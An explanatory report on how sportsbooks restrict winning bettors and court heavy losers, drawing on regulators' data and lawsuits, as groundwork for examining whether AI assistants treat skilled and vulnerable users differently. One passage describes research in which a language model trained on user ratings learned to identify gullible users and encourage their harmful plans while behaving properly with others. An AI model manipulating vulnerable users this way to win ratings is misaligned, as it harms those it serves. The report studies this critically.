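# Personalized AI services that treat skilled and vulnerable users differently

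## Two kinds of customer and why a company might treat them differently

An online sportsbook takes bets on sporting events through a website or phone app. The American industry grew up after 2018, when the Supreme Court let states legalize sports betting. Thirty-eight states have done so, and Americans have wagered more than $550 billion since the ruling, according to *American Moneyline* (Coyne, 2026). Sportsbooks record every bet a customer makes and use the record to decide how much that customer may stake and what gifts to send. They tend to restrict people who bet well and court people who lose heavily.

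AI assistants now hold records of their users too, often more intimate ones, and some of their companies earn money from advertising, commissions, subscriptions or the time people spend talking to the assistant. Such a company could have the same reasons as a sportsbook to sort its users. Its assistant could also end up sorting them without anyone at the company asking for it.

Suppose two customers, Nora and Paul, use the same betting app. Nora compares several sportsbooks and bets only when the odds look too generous. After a few months, the company cuts her maximum stake per game to a small fraction of the usual limit. Paul bets most evenings and loses steadily. The company assigns him a VIP host, an employee who uses personal contact, credits and gifts to keep high-spending customers betting.

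Both customers have real counterparts. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) describes how researchers staked $50 a time on odds they judged too generous. A few months after they began using real money, bookmakers started to limit their accounts, mostly by refusing bets or offering to take less than $50, and the researchers gave up. Paul's counterpart is Joe Early, a restaurant manager profiled in *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026). Early lost more than $100,000 on the DraftKings app while addicted to gambling. In the spring of 2025, he shot baskets on the Boston Celtics' home court as DraftKings' guest.

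The Massachusetts Gaming Commission has since checked whether such cases are typical, using account data from the state's licensed operators. A staff memorandum in its *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who regularly got better odds than those offered just before the game (measured by "closing line value") tended to have a lower "stake factor", the share of the normal maximum bet that a company allows a particular customer. Customers with raised limits were far more likely to be VIPs.

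### How a sportsbook earns money

The standard American price on an evenly matched game, as Fox Sports explains it, requires a customer to risk $110 to win $100, whichever side he picks. Suppose each side really does win half the time. Paul, who has no special insight, can then expect this from each bet:

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $110 = −$5

The company expects to keep $5 of every $110 he stakes, or about 4.5%. Bettors call this share the margin, the vig or the hold. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) gives the general formula using decimal odds, the total a winning bet returns per dollar staked. If S is the sum of one divided by the odds for every possible outcome, the margin is (S − 1) / S. At $110 to win $100, the decimal odds are 1.909 on each side, so S is 1.0476 and the margin is again 4.5%.

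The formula is right only when the company has judged the probabilities correctly, and Nora makes her living in the gap. At this price she breaks even if she wins 52.4% of her bets (110 divided by 210). Say she finds enough mistakes to win 55%. Her expected result is 0.55 × $100 − 0.45 × $110, a gain of $5.50 per bet, and the company pays it. Over a year of 500 bets each, the two customers look like this from the company's side:

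| Customer | Wins | Company's expected result per $110 bet | Over 500 bets | Over 500 bets if the company changes the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 50% | +$5.00 | +$2,500 | +$25,000 at $1,100 a bet |
| Nora | 55% | −$5.50 | −$2,750 | −$275 at $11 a bet |

The company's gain or loss grows in proportion to the stake, so the maximum bet is an obvious limit to adjust. This is also why the company gives gifts. If steak dinners and free credits get Paul to raise his bets from $110 to $1,100, the company can spend several thousand dollars on him and still make a profit.

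Sportsbooks estimate a probability, build in a margin, and accept that they will lose on some games. Each customer is therefore profitable or unprofitable individually, and a sportsbook can make more money if it knows which. A popular explanation, which Fox Sports also uses, is that the sportsbook takes equal money on both sides, pays the winners out of the losers' stakes and keeps the difference. It would then have no reason to care who wins, or to treat customers differently. The economist Whelan, in *Calculating the Sportsbook's Hold Percentage*, recommends ignoring such accounts because sportsbooks do not work that way.

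Nora costs the company money, but she doesn't necessarily threaten its profit. *The profit-bias identity in sports betting* (2026) gives the conditions under which a sportsbook and a small skilled bettor can both expect a profit at the same posted price. Suppose the public splits its money evenly on a game that the home team will win 55% of the time. The company earns $10 on every $220 of public money whichever team wins, and Nora, betting on the home team, still expects her $5.50. This holds only if her stake is negligible compared with everyone else's, because enough money from bettors like her would wipe out the company's profit. Still, a sportsbook that refuses a $50 bet is cutting an expense it could survive.

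In practice sportsbooks keep much more than 4.5%. American commercial sportsbooks took in $166.94 billion in bets in 2025 and kept $16.89 billion, about 10%, according to industry figures in Legal Sports Report's *Sportsbooks Make More Money From Slower Betting Growth In 2025*. BetMGM kept 9.96% of the money bet with it in Massachusetts in June 2026, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *BetMGM Cat. 3 Sports Wagering Revenue Report June 2026*. Parlays, which combine several wagers and pay only if all of them win, help explain the gap. The margins compound, so a parlay of three standard bets, at odds that simply multiply, carries a margin of 13%. A company can therefore nearly triple what it expects to earn from each dollar Paul bets by putting parlays at the top of his screen, without changing any prices. An assistant that recommends products can also steer customers toward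 those with higher margins.

### Skilled and vulnerable users

A skilled user is a customer who understands the product well enough to get more from it than the company would like. Nora is one, and so is someone who knows to ask a shopping assistant for a neutral comparison that includes products that earn the company no commission. A person can be skilled with one app but not with another.

A vulnerable user is a customer whose addiction, distress, dependence, poverty, age or lack of understanding makes harmful offers more likely to succeed. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, uses a similar idea. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) describes a spectrum of risk along which any customer may move, and lists four things that raise the risk: poor health, life events such as bereavement or a breakup, low resilience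 to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as weak knowledge of finance. Only low capability resembles a lack of skill, and an expert can experience any of the other three.

They happened to Kavita Fischer, a psychiatrist in Pennsylvania. Sayre (2024), in *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked*, describes how Fischer began playing casino games on her phone after a divorce, starting once her sons were asleep and continuing late into the night. She understood addiction professionally and told her sister that she had a gambling problem. In one year she lost more than $400,000 of her own money, while a VIP host at DraftKings sent her credits. Fischer was not a skilled user in Nora's sense, because she mostly played slot-style games, which have no mispriced odds to find. But her case shows that a person can know exactly what is happening to her and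 still be unable to stop it.

A person's vulnerability can also change over time. A programmer who gets an assistant to remove the sponsored results from a laptop comparison is a skilled user. A week later she has lost her job, and at two in the morning she asks the assistant whether to put her severance pay into a cryptocurrency. She has the same technical knowledge but may be much easier to persuade. An examiner who permanently classifies each person as "skilled" or "vulnerable" will miss cases like hers. The FCA estimated that 46% of British adults had some characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020 and 53% that October, after the pandemic had arrived. The rise is a rough measure because the figures come from different surveys and, as the FCA notes, not everyone with such a characteristic is in fact vulnerable.

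A company's records can show some of these changes. Coyne reports strong associations between addiction and gambling late at night, betting on credit and spending large sums quickly, all of which a betting app can log. Revenue records are less informative about harm. A lost dollar is worth the same to the sportsbook whoever loses it, but in one model Coyne cites, an extra dollar of online betting reduces household savings by an estimated $0.99 on average and $3.07 in households with low savings.

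### The parts of an AI assistant

An AI assistant is software that answers requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks such as booking a flight or buying a product. It is built around a language model, a program trained to produce text in response to text. The company usually serves the same model to many people. Its software personalizes answers mostly by giving the model other material along with the user's question.

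That material includes the system prompt, a set of instructions to the model from the company running the assistant. Users normally do not see it. A system prompt may set the tone, rule out certain topics or specify which partner's products the model should mention first. A company can write different system prompts for different groups of users.

Memory is information about a user that the software saves from earlier conversations and adds to the model's input in later ones. Users don't have to repeat details such as their allergies, but the model can also receive information about a divorce, a debt or a habit of accepting the first suggestion when the conversation is about something else.

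Reinforcement learning trains a model by making it more likely to repeat responses that earned a high score. The score can come from paid reviewers or from users, for instance when they press a thumbs-up button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says user ratings appeal to companies because they cost nothing to collect, fit commercial goals such as satisfaction and engagement, and could make answers suit each person better. But people sometimes give high ratings to answers that are bad for them.

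### Three ways unequal treatment arises

Users can sort themselves by what they know to ask. Someone who asks an assistant for "a good credit card" gets whatever it recommends by default. Someone who asks for the fees and interest rates of every card, including those that pay the company nothing, gets a better answer from the same model under the same instructions. The company needs no information about either person, only a default that suits the company. Users also sort themselves when betting apps offer safety tools to everyone. Coyne cites an Australian company where 0.8% of 200,000 users had set a deposit limit, although 7.7% of regular gamblers fall into the high-risk class. Higher-risk gamblers are less likely than recreational ones to use such tools.

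A company can also sort users by behavioral profiling, which means predicting a customer's value, skill or weakness from records of what the customer does. When a sportsbook lowers Nora's limit and assigns Paul a host, somebody has chosen the criteria, even if software applies them. A company that offers an AI assistant could do the same by labeling accounts and giving each label a different system prompt or set of offers.

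Finally, a trained system can learn to sort users without being told to. Williams and colleagues showed this with a small language model that had already gone through safety training. They had it act as a therapist for simulated users who were tempted by harmful behavior such as drug use, and trained it on those users' ratings. Most users rated sound advice highly. A minority were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to responses that harmed them, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when gameable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from those hints and encourage their harmful plans, while still behaving properly with the rest. Because the researchers planted the hints and simulated the ratings, the experiment shows that ratings can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often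 it happens in commercial products.

The evidence to look for depends on how users come to be treated differently. If users sort themselves, identical requests get identical answers, and the gap appears only when an examiner varies the request. Profiling leaves traces inside the company, such as a label in a database or an instruction in a system prompt. Learned sorting may leave no written trace of intent, so an examiner has to look for it in the assistant's answers and in the scores the company used for training. One product can combine all three.

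Treating customers differently can be good for them. The FCA expects firms to take particular care with vulnerable customers, and it is right for an assistant to answer a distressed person more gently than a cheerful one. So an examiner has to determine whether the assistant serves some users worse, or pushes them toward harm, because their lack of skill or their vulnerability makes that profitable or earns a higher score in training.

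This report begins with sportsbooks because regulators and reporters have documented both how they limit customers who win and how they court those who lose. It then sets out a standard for calling unequal treatment exploitation. Using that standard, an examiner can trace where an assistant's revenue depends on who the user is, check what its training rewards, and compare the results of tests researchers have already run. The report then describes how to test an assistant from outside with matched users and which records to request from the company. It ends with rules that could prevent or punish exploitation, followed by an assessment of what the evidence supports and what would settle the remaining questions.

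## How sportsbooks limit customers who win

### Measuring skill with closing line value

Sportsbooks adjust their odds until an event begins, as injury news arrives and customers place bets. The final odds, called the closing line, reflect more information than earlier odds, so bettors and sportsbooks use them as a benchmark. Someone who often bets just before the odds get worse is probably spotting errors before the company corrects them. Closing line value measures how much better a bettor's odds were than the closing line.

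Suppose Nora backs a team at decimal odds of 2.10, so that a $100 bet returns $210 if the team wins. By the start of the game the odds have fallen to 2.00. If 2.00 is a fair price, with no margin in it, the team wins half the time, and each dollar Nora staked returns 0.5 × 2.10 = $1.05 on average. Her bet is worth 5% of her stake. In general:

closing line value = (odds taken ÷ fair closing odds) − 1

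The odds on the screen include a margin, which the calculation has to remove. If both teams close at 1.909, each has an implied chance of 52.4%, and the two add up to 104.8%. Dividing each by the total gives 50%, or fair odds of 2.00. Comparing Nora's 2.10 directly with 1.909 would put her advantage at 10% instead of the correct 5%.

The company would learn much less from her profits. If Nora places 100 of these $100 bets, she can expect to make $500, but she still has about a 31% chance of being behind. A customer with no skill who places 100 bets at 1.909 on even contests has the same 31% chance of being ahead. But the odds should move in an unskilled customer's favor only about half the time. If Nora beats the closing line on 45 of her first 50 bets, the company can be fairly sure that she is skilled, whether she is ahead or behind. This measure is less reliable in obscure markets, where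 the closing odds may be inaccurate, and it doesn't suit bets placed during a game.

### Cutting the maximum bet

Once a sportsbook has identified Nora as skilled, it can offer her the same odds but lower her stake factor. If most customers may bet up to $1,000 on a game and her stake factor is 1%, she may bet up to $10. At a closing line value of 5%, her expected gain on a maximum bet falls from $50 to $0.50. A stake factor above 100% lets a customer bet more than the standard maximum.

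Companies use different scales for the factor, with a default of 1, 100 or 200, so an examiner has to convert the figures before comparing them. A customer can also have different factors for different sports. Customers can sometimes see the effect themselves. At a public hearing in September 2024, the betting writer Jeff Edelstein said he saw one maximum for a bet on FanDuel before logging in and a different, personal maximum afterward, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes 9.11.24 OPEN* (2024).

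### The Massachusetts study

The commission held that hearing because customers had complained that sportsbooks limited them without telling them. Every operator had agreed to attend an earlier discussion in May, but only Bally's came. Ten operators attended in September, and several commissioners asked for data at the end of the session.

On December 10, 2024, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's staff asked operators how many customers they had registered in the state and how many had the default stake factor. For every customer above or below the default, the staff also asked for the stake factor, the closing line value and whether the customer had a VIP host. In June 2025, the staff asked for the same details as of June 1 for the same accounts, to see whether changes in skill led to changes in limits. *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that seven operators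 answered and that a data analyst helped the staff interpret the answers.

On average, operators had limited 0.64% of accounts as of December 2024. Most of those limits were severe:

| Stake factor as a share of the default | Share of limited accounts | Maximum bet if the default is $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 12.7% | Under $10 |
| 1–24% | 57.6% | $10–$240 |
| 25–49% | 11.9% | $250–$490 |
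| 50–74% | 14.3% | $500–$740 |
| 75–99% | 3.4% | $750–$990 |

Customers who consistently beat the closing line tended to have lower stake factors, while other customers were more likely to have raised ones. Very few customers with lowered limits were VIPs.

More surprisingly, the June data showed that most customers' stake factors had not changed in six months, even when their closing line value had changed substantially. Perhaps six months is too short, or a customer who can bet only $10 no longer bets enough for the company to learn much about her. A company might also suspect her of placing bad bets on purpose to get her limit raised. But the result would also fit companies classifying a customer once and seldom checking again. Dorson quotes Commissioner Eileen O'Brien as wanting to know "when and how people get out" of the box.

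For the study, staff requested closing line values only for customers whose stake factor differed from the default, and just counted everyone else. The data can therefore show that customers with lowered limits bet better than customers with raised ones, but not what share of all skilled bettors the companies limited. The June request covered the same accounts, so it could not show how fast a company reacts when an ordinary customer starts to bet well.

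That missing share matters more than the 0.64%. Imagine a sportsbook with 10,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to skilled bettors. It limits 64 accounts, including 50 that belong to skilled bettors. The company can truthfully say that it limits fewer than 1% of its customers, although it has limited half of the skilled ones and about one in 700 of the rest. CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors* reported that operators had assured the commission that limits affect no more than 1% of bettors. The study supported that claim, but we can learn little from the overall percentage about how operators treat people like Nora.

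Outsiders can't fill the gap, because the operators supplied their data voluntarily and the Massachusetts Gaming Commission promised to keep it confidential. The commission discussed individual companies in a closed session of about 23 minutes, according to its *Meeting Minutes 9.30.25 OPEN* (2025). The public memorandum contains no correlation coefficient, so outsiders can't judge how strong the link is. Staff also cautioned that they had tested only for a correlation and that other variables probably affect stake factors. They counted accounts rather than people, so a bettor limited by four companies appears four times.

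### The British figures

Britain's Gambling Commission published a larger set of figures in July 2025, based on data it had requested from major online betting firms on almost 15 million customer accounts (SBC News, 2025). The figures covered 2024 and counted only restrictions that firms imposed for commercial reasons, excluding those meant to prevent money laundering or gambling harm.

Companies had restricted 643,779 accounts, or 4.31% of the total, according to the law firm Wiggin's *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*. They had reduced the stake factor on 2.68% of all active accounts and closed 2.23%. They had blocked betting on 0.83% without formally closing them, and had barred 0.25% from particular markets. These categories overlap, since many customers have their stakes cut before the company closes their accounts. On almost 60% of the accounts with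 reduced stake factors, customers could bet no more than a tenth of what they wanted, according to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*.

The British and Massachusetts figures measure different things, so the sevenfold gap between them doesn't show that British companies restrict customers seven times as often. The Massachusetts figure covers only lowered stake factors, for which the British equivalent is 2.68%. The British data covered active accounts over a year. The Massachusetts data covered limits in place on one day for everyone who had registered since betting began there, probably including many people who had signed up for a promotion and left.

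Many serious bettors will find even 4.31% implausibly low. In a Racing Post survey, 31.8% of respondents reported a restriction on at least one account in the past year. The newspaper's readers are likely to follow racing closely, and those with a grievance may have been more inclined to answer. The survey figure is also a share of people, while the regulator's is a share of accounts, so a bettor with one restricted account and nine unrestricted ones counts as restricted in the survey but adds only one restricted account out of ten to the regulator's data.

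The British figures also include whether each customer was in lifetime profit, which Massachusetts did not publish. About 47% of restricted accounts were in profit, compared with 25% of all active accounts. Combined with the overall restriction rate, these percentages imply that companies had restricted about 7.9% of the accounts in profit and 3.1% of the others, so a profitable account was roughly two and a half times as likely to be restricted. Companies still left about 92% of profitable accounts unrestricted.

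### Restricted customers who lose

Just over half of the restricted customers were losing money overall. Some were probably skilled but unlucky. Even after 1,000 bets with a 5% advantage, Nora has about a 7% chance of being behind. She may also have lost money for years before she learned to bet well.

Other limited customers who lost money at one sportsbook may have been winning elsewhere. Suppose two sportsbooks each offer odds of 2.10 on a different player in a tennis match. A customer who bets $100 at each gets back $210 whoever wins, for a certain profit of $10. Bettors call this arbitrage. She still loses $100 at one of the sportsbooks, and if her bets there keep losing, her account will show a loss even though she makes money overall. That sportsbook still has a reason to limit her, because she bets there only when its odds are unusually generous.

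Sportsbooks restrict some customers by mistake. BetMGM's deputy general counsel, Jeremy Kolman, told the Massachusetts commissioners that the company could deem a self-described casual bettor an "advantage player", the industry's term for someone with an edge. A Fanatics representative admitted that his company had also made errors, but said it did not aim to restrict casual customers. BetMGM's Sarah Brennan said the company had resolved the cases of casual bettors it had wrongly restricted.

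The published figures don't show how many of the restricted customers who lost money were skilled bettors. A regulator could estimate this by calculating closing line value for their accounts. High values would suggest that the companies had recognized these customers' skill before they made a profit. If the values were similar to everyone else's, the companies would be restricting many ordinary customers by mistake or for reasons unrelated to skill.

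In either case, the companies are acting on predictions. FanDuel's Cory Fox told the commissioners that the company looks at the markets a customer chooses, the types of bet and their outcomes to guide decisions about future bets. An examiner who checks only how a company treats customers who have already cost it money will miss how it treats customers it expects to cost it money later.

### The argument over limits

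The operators' main defense is that they can't price every bet correctly. In testimony reported by CBS Sports, Fox said that FanDuel may offer up to 37,000 wagers across 2,700 events and that "some users may have more information than we do". Some customers use software to place bets rapidly, and others coordinate in syndicates that back the same outcome at once. A spectator at a game can also bet on a play a second or two before the odds change, a practice called courtsiding. The operators argue that without individual limits, they would have to offer fewer markets or lower the maximum bet for everybody.

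Brennan added that limiting a few players lets BetMGM offer better odds to the rest. This is plausible, but the size of the benefit depends on how much skilled bettors stake. Suppose they place 5% of the money and gain 5% on it, while the company keeps 4.5% of everyone else's. To keep earning 4.5% overall, the company would have to raise its margin on ordinary customers to about 5%. Paul would pay roughly 55 cents more on each $110 bet. If skilled bettors placed only 1% of the money, he would pay about 10 cents more. The operators have not published skilled bettors' actual share, so customers can't tell how much the limits save or whether the companies pass the saving on.

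Fox also pointed out that only 0.043% of bets on FanDuel reach the customer's personal maximum. This suggests that few people run into a limit on a typical day. It doesn't show that limits are harmless, because someone who can bet only $2 may stop using the app, and the figure leaves out bets that she never places.

Another defense of limits is that they protect sport from corruption. Andrew Steffen of the commission's staff said in March 2024 that sportsbooks set them partly to preserve the integrity of events (Vixio, *Massachusetts Regulators Question Wager Limits Imposed By Sportsbooks*, 2024). A low maximum bet reduces what someone can earn from a fixed match. But Nora can beat the closing line by comparing prices on her phone, and a company that limits her for doing so is protecting its revenue.

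The operators also have a strong legal position. Steffen confirmed that Massachusetts rules let them limit a customer's bets at any time. Ifrah Law's *Massachusetts Gaming Commission Signals Intent to Regulate Sports Wagering Limits* calls limits a strategic business decision and argues that customers have fair warning because the platforms' rules mention them. British law gives nobody a right to place a bet. Companies there must not discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics, but Wiggin points out that these do not include being a successful gambler.

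Bettors mostly answer that the practice is unfair whether or not it is legal. At the hearing, Richard Schuetz, who leads a bettors' advocacy group, compared it to an art auction that bans buyers who know anything about art. He said companies that can't update their odds fast enough to stop courtsiding shouldn't offer those bets. O'Brien said she would rather companies fix their data feeds than cut off customers. The consultant Dustin Gouker told the commission in a presentation that Massachusetts sportsbooks have, at least in the past, advertised themselves as places where anyone can win.

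Brianne Doura-Schawohl, a consultant on responsible gambling, told the commissioners that sportsbooks punish people for winning and reward big bettors for losing a lot. Earlier in the hearing, O'Brien had brought up the perception that sportsbooks entice customers to keep betting until they run out of money or get banned. Representatives of FanDuel, Fanatics and BetMGM disagreed and cited their programs to protect customers from harm. Ken Fuchs of Caesars said his company does not ban customers for beating it. The later study doesn't quite contradict him, because a customer can beat the closing line and still lose, but a company that limits customers for beating the closing line does so because it expects them to win.

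Prime Sports, a small sportsbook, offers some evidence that a company can operate without limiting individual customers. Its executive chairman, Joe Brennan Jr., said that any customer may bet the posted maximum. When a skilled bettor places a large bet, the company uses it as information and may adjust its odds before accepting more. "Those players are working for us, in a way," he said. Larger companies could not easily copy this, because Prime Sports sets its own odds and offers fewer parlays, the high-margin bets that its rivals emphasize.

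It is also unclear what would happen if a government made the larger companies accept every customer's bets. According to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's minutes, Fox claimed that operators' revenue "plummeted" in the limited examples from Australia and Spain, but the minutes contain no figures to support him. Gouker predicted worse odds, fewer markets and fewer promotions. He based this on an imperfect comparison with Illinois, where some operators responded to a tax on each bet by adding surcharges or setting minimum stakes.

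Limits may have harmful side effects. The journalist David Hill told the hearing that offshore sportsbooks in Costa Rica had lost customers to legal American companies, then regained some after those companies limited them. Hill got this account from the offshore operators, who have an interest in telling it. Britain's regulator is looking into whether restrictions push people toward illegal companies or lead them to open accounts in other people's names, which would weaken checks against crime and harm.

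Operators have a better case for limiting some bettors than for not telling them about the limits. Jake List of DraftKings warned that detailed explanations would help customers evade the controls, and an exact list of triggers might well do so. But a company can tell Nora that her maximum bet is $10 before she deposits $1,000 without revealing how it identified her. Gouker noted that casinos generally tell card counters why they have limited them. Since June 2026, Massachusetts has required sportsbooks to notify customers they limit and give a specific reason (Edelstein, 2026, *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why*).

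### Automated tools

Software clearly enforces the limits, since an app can show a customer her personal maximum as soon as she logs in. Much less is public about how companies decide whom to limit. At the September 2024 hearing, Kolman said BetMGM's trading team makes those decisions after considering many factors. When O'Brien asked whether the analysis used artificial intelligence, Kolman said he didn't know enough to answer, and nobody from the trading team was on the call.

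In April 2025, the commission's staff asked all the online operators in writing whether they used AI to raise or lower stake factors or to assign VIP hosts, and which metrics they used to decide on limits. The answers are confidential.

Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* describes some of the notices that limited customers now receive. One from DraftKings attributed the limit to activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency". Most of those from Fanatics mentioned behavior that matched "a network of restricted users", so Fanatics seems to compare customers with others it has already restricted. A company with many accounts would probably use software for that, though a person could still make the final decision. If Fanatics does compare customers this way, one mistaken restriction could make the next more likely, because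 an ordinary customer who happens to bet like a wrongly restricted one would look suspicious too.

Commission staff allege that Fanatics failed to notify 132 customers whose betting it had limited between July 29 and September 7, 2026, according to *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* (Mullan, 2026). The commission has not made a final finding.

On October 9, 2026, the commission sent the operators a broader set of questions, with answers due by November 3. *Massachusetts Sets AI Disclosure Deadline For Sportsbooks* (Mullan, 2026) reports that the commission's definition of automated decision-making includes any system that uses data or statistics to influence decisions about customers, even if an employee reviews the result. A company therefore can't leave out a program that flags skilled bettors just because a trader approves each limit. But answering is voluntary,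 and the commission has promised to keep these answers confidential too.

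## How sportsbooks profile customers and court those who lose heavily

A sportsbook can use the same kinds of records to identify Nora's skill and to estimate how much it could earn from Paul. Companies rarely disclose how they do this, but a British lawsuit forced one to reveal a good deal. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM to protect his identity, lost more than £45,000 with Sky Betting and Gaming over almost ten years, his lawyer told Insurance Journal (2025). He sued Sky over its use of his data during the last two years of that period, from 2017 to early 2019. Sky says it has significantly changed its controls since then.

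### From a bet to an offer

Sky kept about 500 pieces of information on each customer and updated them continuously, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. These included the customer's favorite time of day to gamble and whether Sky considered the customer "high value". RTM requested his data and later obtained more through the lawsuit. The data filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets, according to The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025).

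Sky built its profiles mainly from its own records of customers' betting transactions, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). It used cookies, the small files that track people's browsing, for advertising on social media and other websites, so blocking every cookie would not have stopped Sky from building a detailed profile of a customer.

Sky's marketing staff used the data to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do next. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes several. One predicted which customers who bet before matches would also bet during them, so that staff could find those most open to encouragement. Another predicted which bingo players would try side games. A third flagged customers with "abnormally high" activity on a product so that Sky could improve its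 offers to them.

A simplified example shows how a company could use such a prediction to choose a bonus. Suppose it is considering sending Paul a $20 credit for betting during games. He has a 10% chance of taking up this kind of betting without the credit and a 30% chance with it. If he takes it up, he will stake an extra $12,000 over six months, and the company expects to keep 4.5% of that, or $540. The offer is worth

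(0.30 − 0.10) × $540 − $20 = $88

For a customer whose chance rises only from 10% to 12%, the same credit loses the company $9.20. The calculation doesn't include Paul's income or debts. A company that follows this rule will send the most offers to the people who find them hardest to resist, even if nobody there intends to target addiction.

Sky's marketing staff also monitored how customers responded to campaigns and used the results in later ones, so a customer who deposited money after each email gave the company a reason to send more. In August 2018, Sky selected RTM for 114 email campaigns, almost four a day, according to the High Court judgment quoted in Bailiwick Express' *Alderney linked company used parasitic practices to exploit problem gambler*. The Guardian counted at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018 offering free bets and prizes, and reported that RTM often deposited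 money as a direct result of them. When he stopped using the site, Sky wanted to "win back" a high-value customer.

### How much revenue comes from a few customers

Sportsbooks have good reason to put so much effort into individual customers. In the British Patterns of Play research, which examined 140,000 accounts from July 2018 to June 2019, 5% of the accounts produced more than 70% of the revenue from online betting and gaming, according to GGB News' *U.K. Study*.

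If 1,000 customers together lost £100,000 in a year, split in that proportion, the top 50 would lose at least £1,400 each on average, and the other 950 at most about £32. The company could spend £100 on dinner for one of the top 50 and still keep most of what that customer lost, but the same dinner for one of the others would cost it about three years of that customer's losses.

*The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) also analyzed a year of data from about 140,000 British accounts. The accounts came from seven companies with 85.5% of the country's online betting market, so the sample is unusually broad. In one earlier account study that the paper reviews, 7% of customers supplied 80% of the net revenue from fixed-odds sports betting.

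How much operators depend on their biggest spenders varies by product. Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers* reports that the top 1% of spenders on horse racing generated 52% of operators' revenue from it, while sports betting and bingo depended least on such customers. The 70% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a company that offers only sports betting.

Researchers also have to decide how to count winners. Suppose one customer loses $100, another loses $20 and a third wins $40. The company has earned $80, so the first customer's loss equals 125% of its revenue. Some researchers avoid shares above 100% by counting winners as zero. But Forrest and McHale point out that this hides heavy gamblers who had a lucky year and will probably lose in the next one. Shares from two studies may therefore not be comparable, even when both use account data.

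In the United States, *Sports Betting Policy Effects on Irresponsible Gambling* (Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur, 2024) used consumers' financial transactions, which show deposits and withdrawals but not individual bets. Clark (2024) reports that in one version of this research, 96% of 717,724 online gamblers appeared to lose money. This figure does not show how much of the total loss came from the heaviest losers. *New Study* (Rose, 2026) reports research by Griffiths and Auer on American online casinos, in which the top 20% of players placed 95% of the money bet. However, money bet is a poor measure of money lost, because games have different margins.

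A Connecticut study estimated that about 2% of people had a severe gambling addiction and that they supplied 51% of sports betting revenue, according to the campaign site article *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers*. This estimate deserves caution. Account records contain no diagnoses, so researchers usually rely on surveys to link spending to addiction, and people remember their gambling badly. Forrest and McHale cite a study that asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost in the past 30 days. Only 4.1% came within 10% of the correct figure.

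Customers who bring in less revenue can also be in danger. *Online Market Launch and the Distribution of Gambling Risk* (McCarthy, Taylor and Wilbur, 2024) studied 1.2 million people in 23 states. It found that wealthier people spend more on gambling, but that spending rises more slowly than income. When online betting became available, the number of people gambling away a large share of their income therefore grew most among those who earned least. A company that looks only at dollars lost could notice a surgeon who loses $6,000 a month and overlook a warehouse worker who loses $600.

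### VIP hosts and the American lawsuits

A sportsbook can assign VIP hosts to its top customers in addition to sending them automated offers. In Massachusetts, customers with raised betting limits were far more likely to have a host. Operators publish little about when they assign hosts or how they pay them, although the pay could affect how hosts behave. A host who earns a commission on deposits would lose income by persuading a customer to stop, but a host on a fixed salary would not, unless the company judged her performance by deposits.

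Customers' lawsuits contain the most detailed descriptions of what hosts do. These are allegations, and most have not gone to trial.

Kavita Fischer, the Pennsylvania psychiatrist who gambled after her divorce, is suing DraftKings for negligence and intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to Front Office Sports' *Lawsuit Says DraftKings VIP Program ‘Preyed On’ Gambling Addicts*, she alleges that DraftKings made her a VIP on December 8, 2022. She says that between January 1 and April 2 she made 446 deposits, nearly five a day, totaling more than $208,000, and lost over $153,000.

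Fischer's emails could matter more to the case than the totals. According to the complaint, she sent her host a message in January saying that she should perhaps "quit gambling completely" and asking for "some VIP love". DraftKings sent her $500 in casino credits that day. On March 21 she asked the company for a loan to pay her mortgage and wrote that she probably needed to stop soon. Her host then asked whether she was still playing within her budget. Over the next week, before she had answered, DraftKings sent her six emails encouraging her to gamble, she alleges.

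If the complaint is accurate, a DraftKings employee recognized the request for a mortgage loan as a possible warning sign, and the promotions continued anyway. The January message is weaker evidence. Fischer asked for a reward while joking about quitting, so DraftKings could argue that the message was ambiguous.

Another complaint, filed in Philadelphia on March 24, 2026, names five hosts as defendants, two from FanDuel and three from DraftKings. The plaintiffs' lawyers believe it is the first online betting suit to name hosts as defendants, according to Northeastern Law's *Landmark Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs, Christopher Sage and Terry Thompson, accuse the hosts of pretending to be their friends and using gifts and credits to keep them betting after they showed signs of addiction.

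Thompson bet more than $22 million with the two companies in about five years and lost more than $1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawsuit accuses FanDuel, DraftKings, and the NFL of profiting from ‘unreasonably dangerous’*. He lost roughly 8% of what he staked, less than the 10% American sportsbooks kept overall in 2025. On these figures, he didn't get unusually bad odds. His losses were large because he bet so much, often on the next few minutes of a football game.

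Thompson alleges that in December 2022, after he had lost heavily, a FanDuel host suggested he take a break and spend Christmas with his family. In January, he says, the host asked him to call about an "emergency", which turned out to be an offer of two Super Bowl tickets and a free hotel stay. Sage alleges that a DraftKings host kept contacting him after he joined Pennsylvania's self-exclusion list, which bars people from gambling at their own request. FanDuel and DraftKings did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

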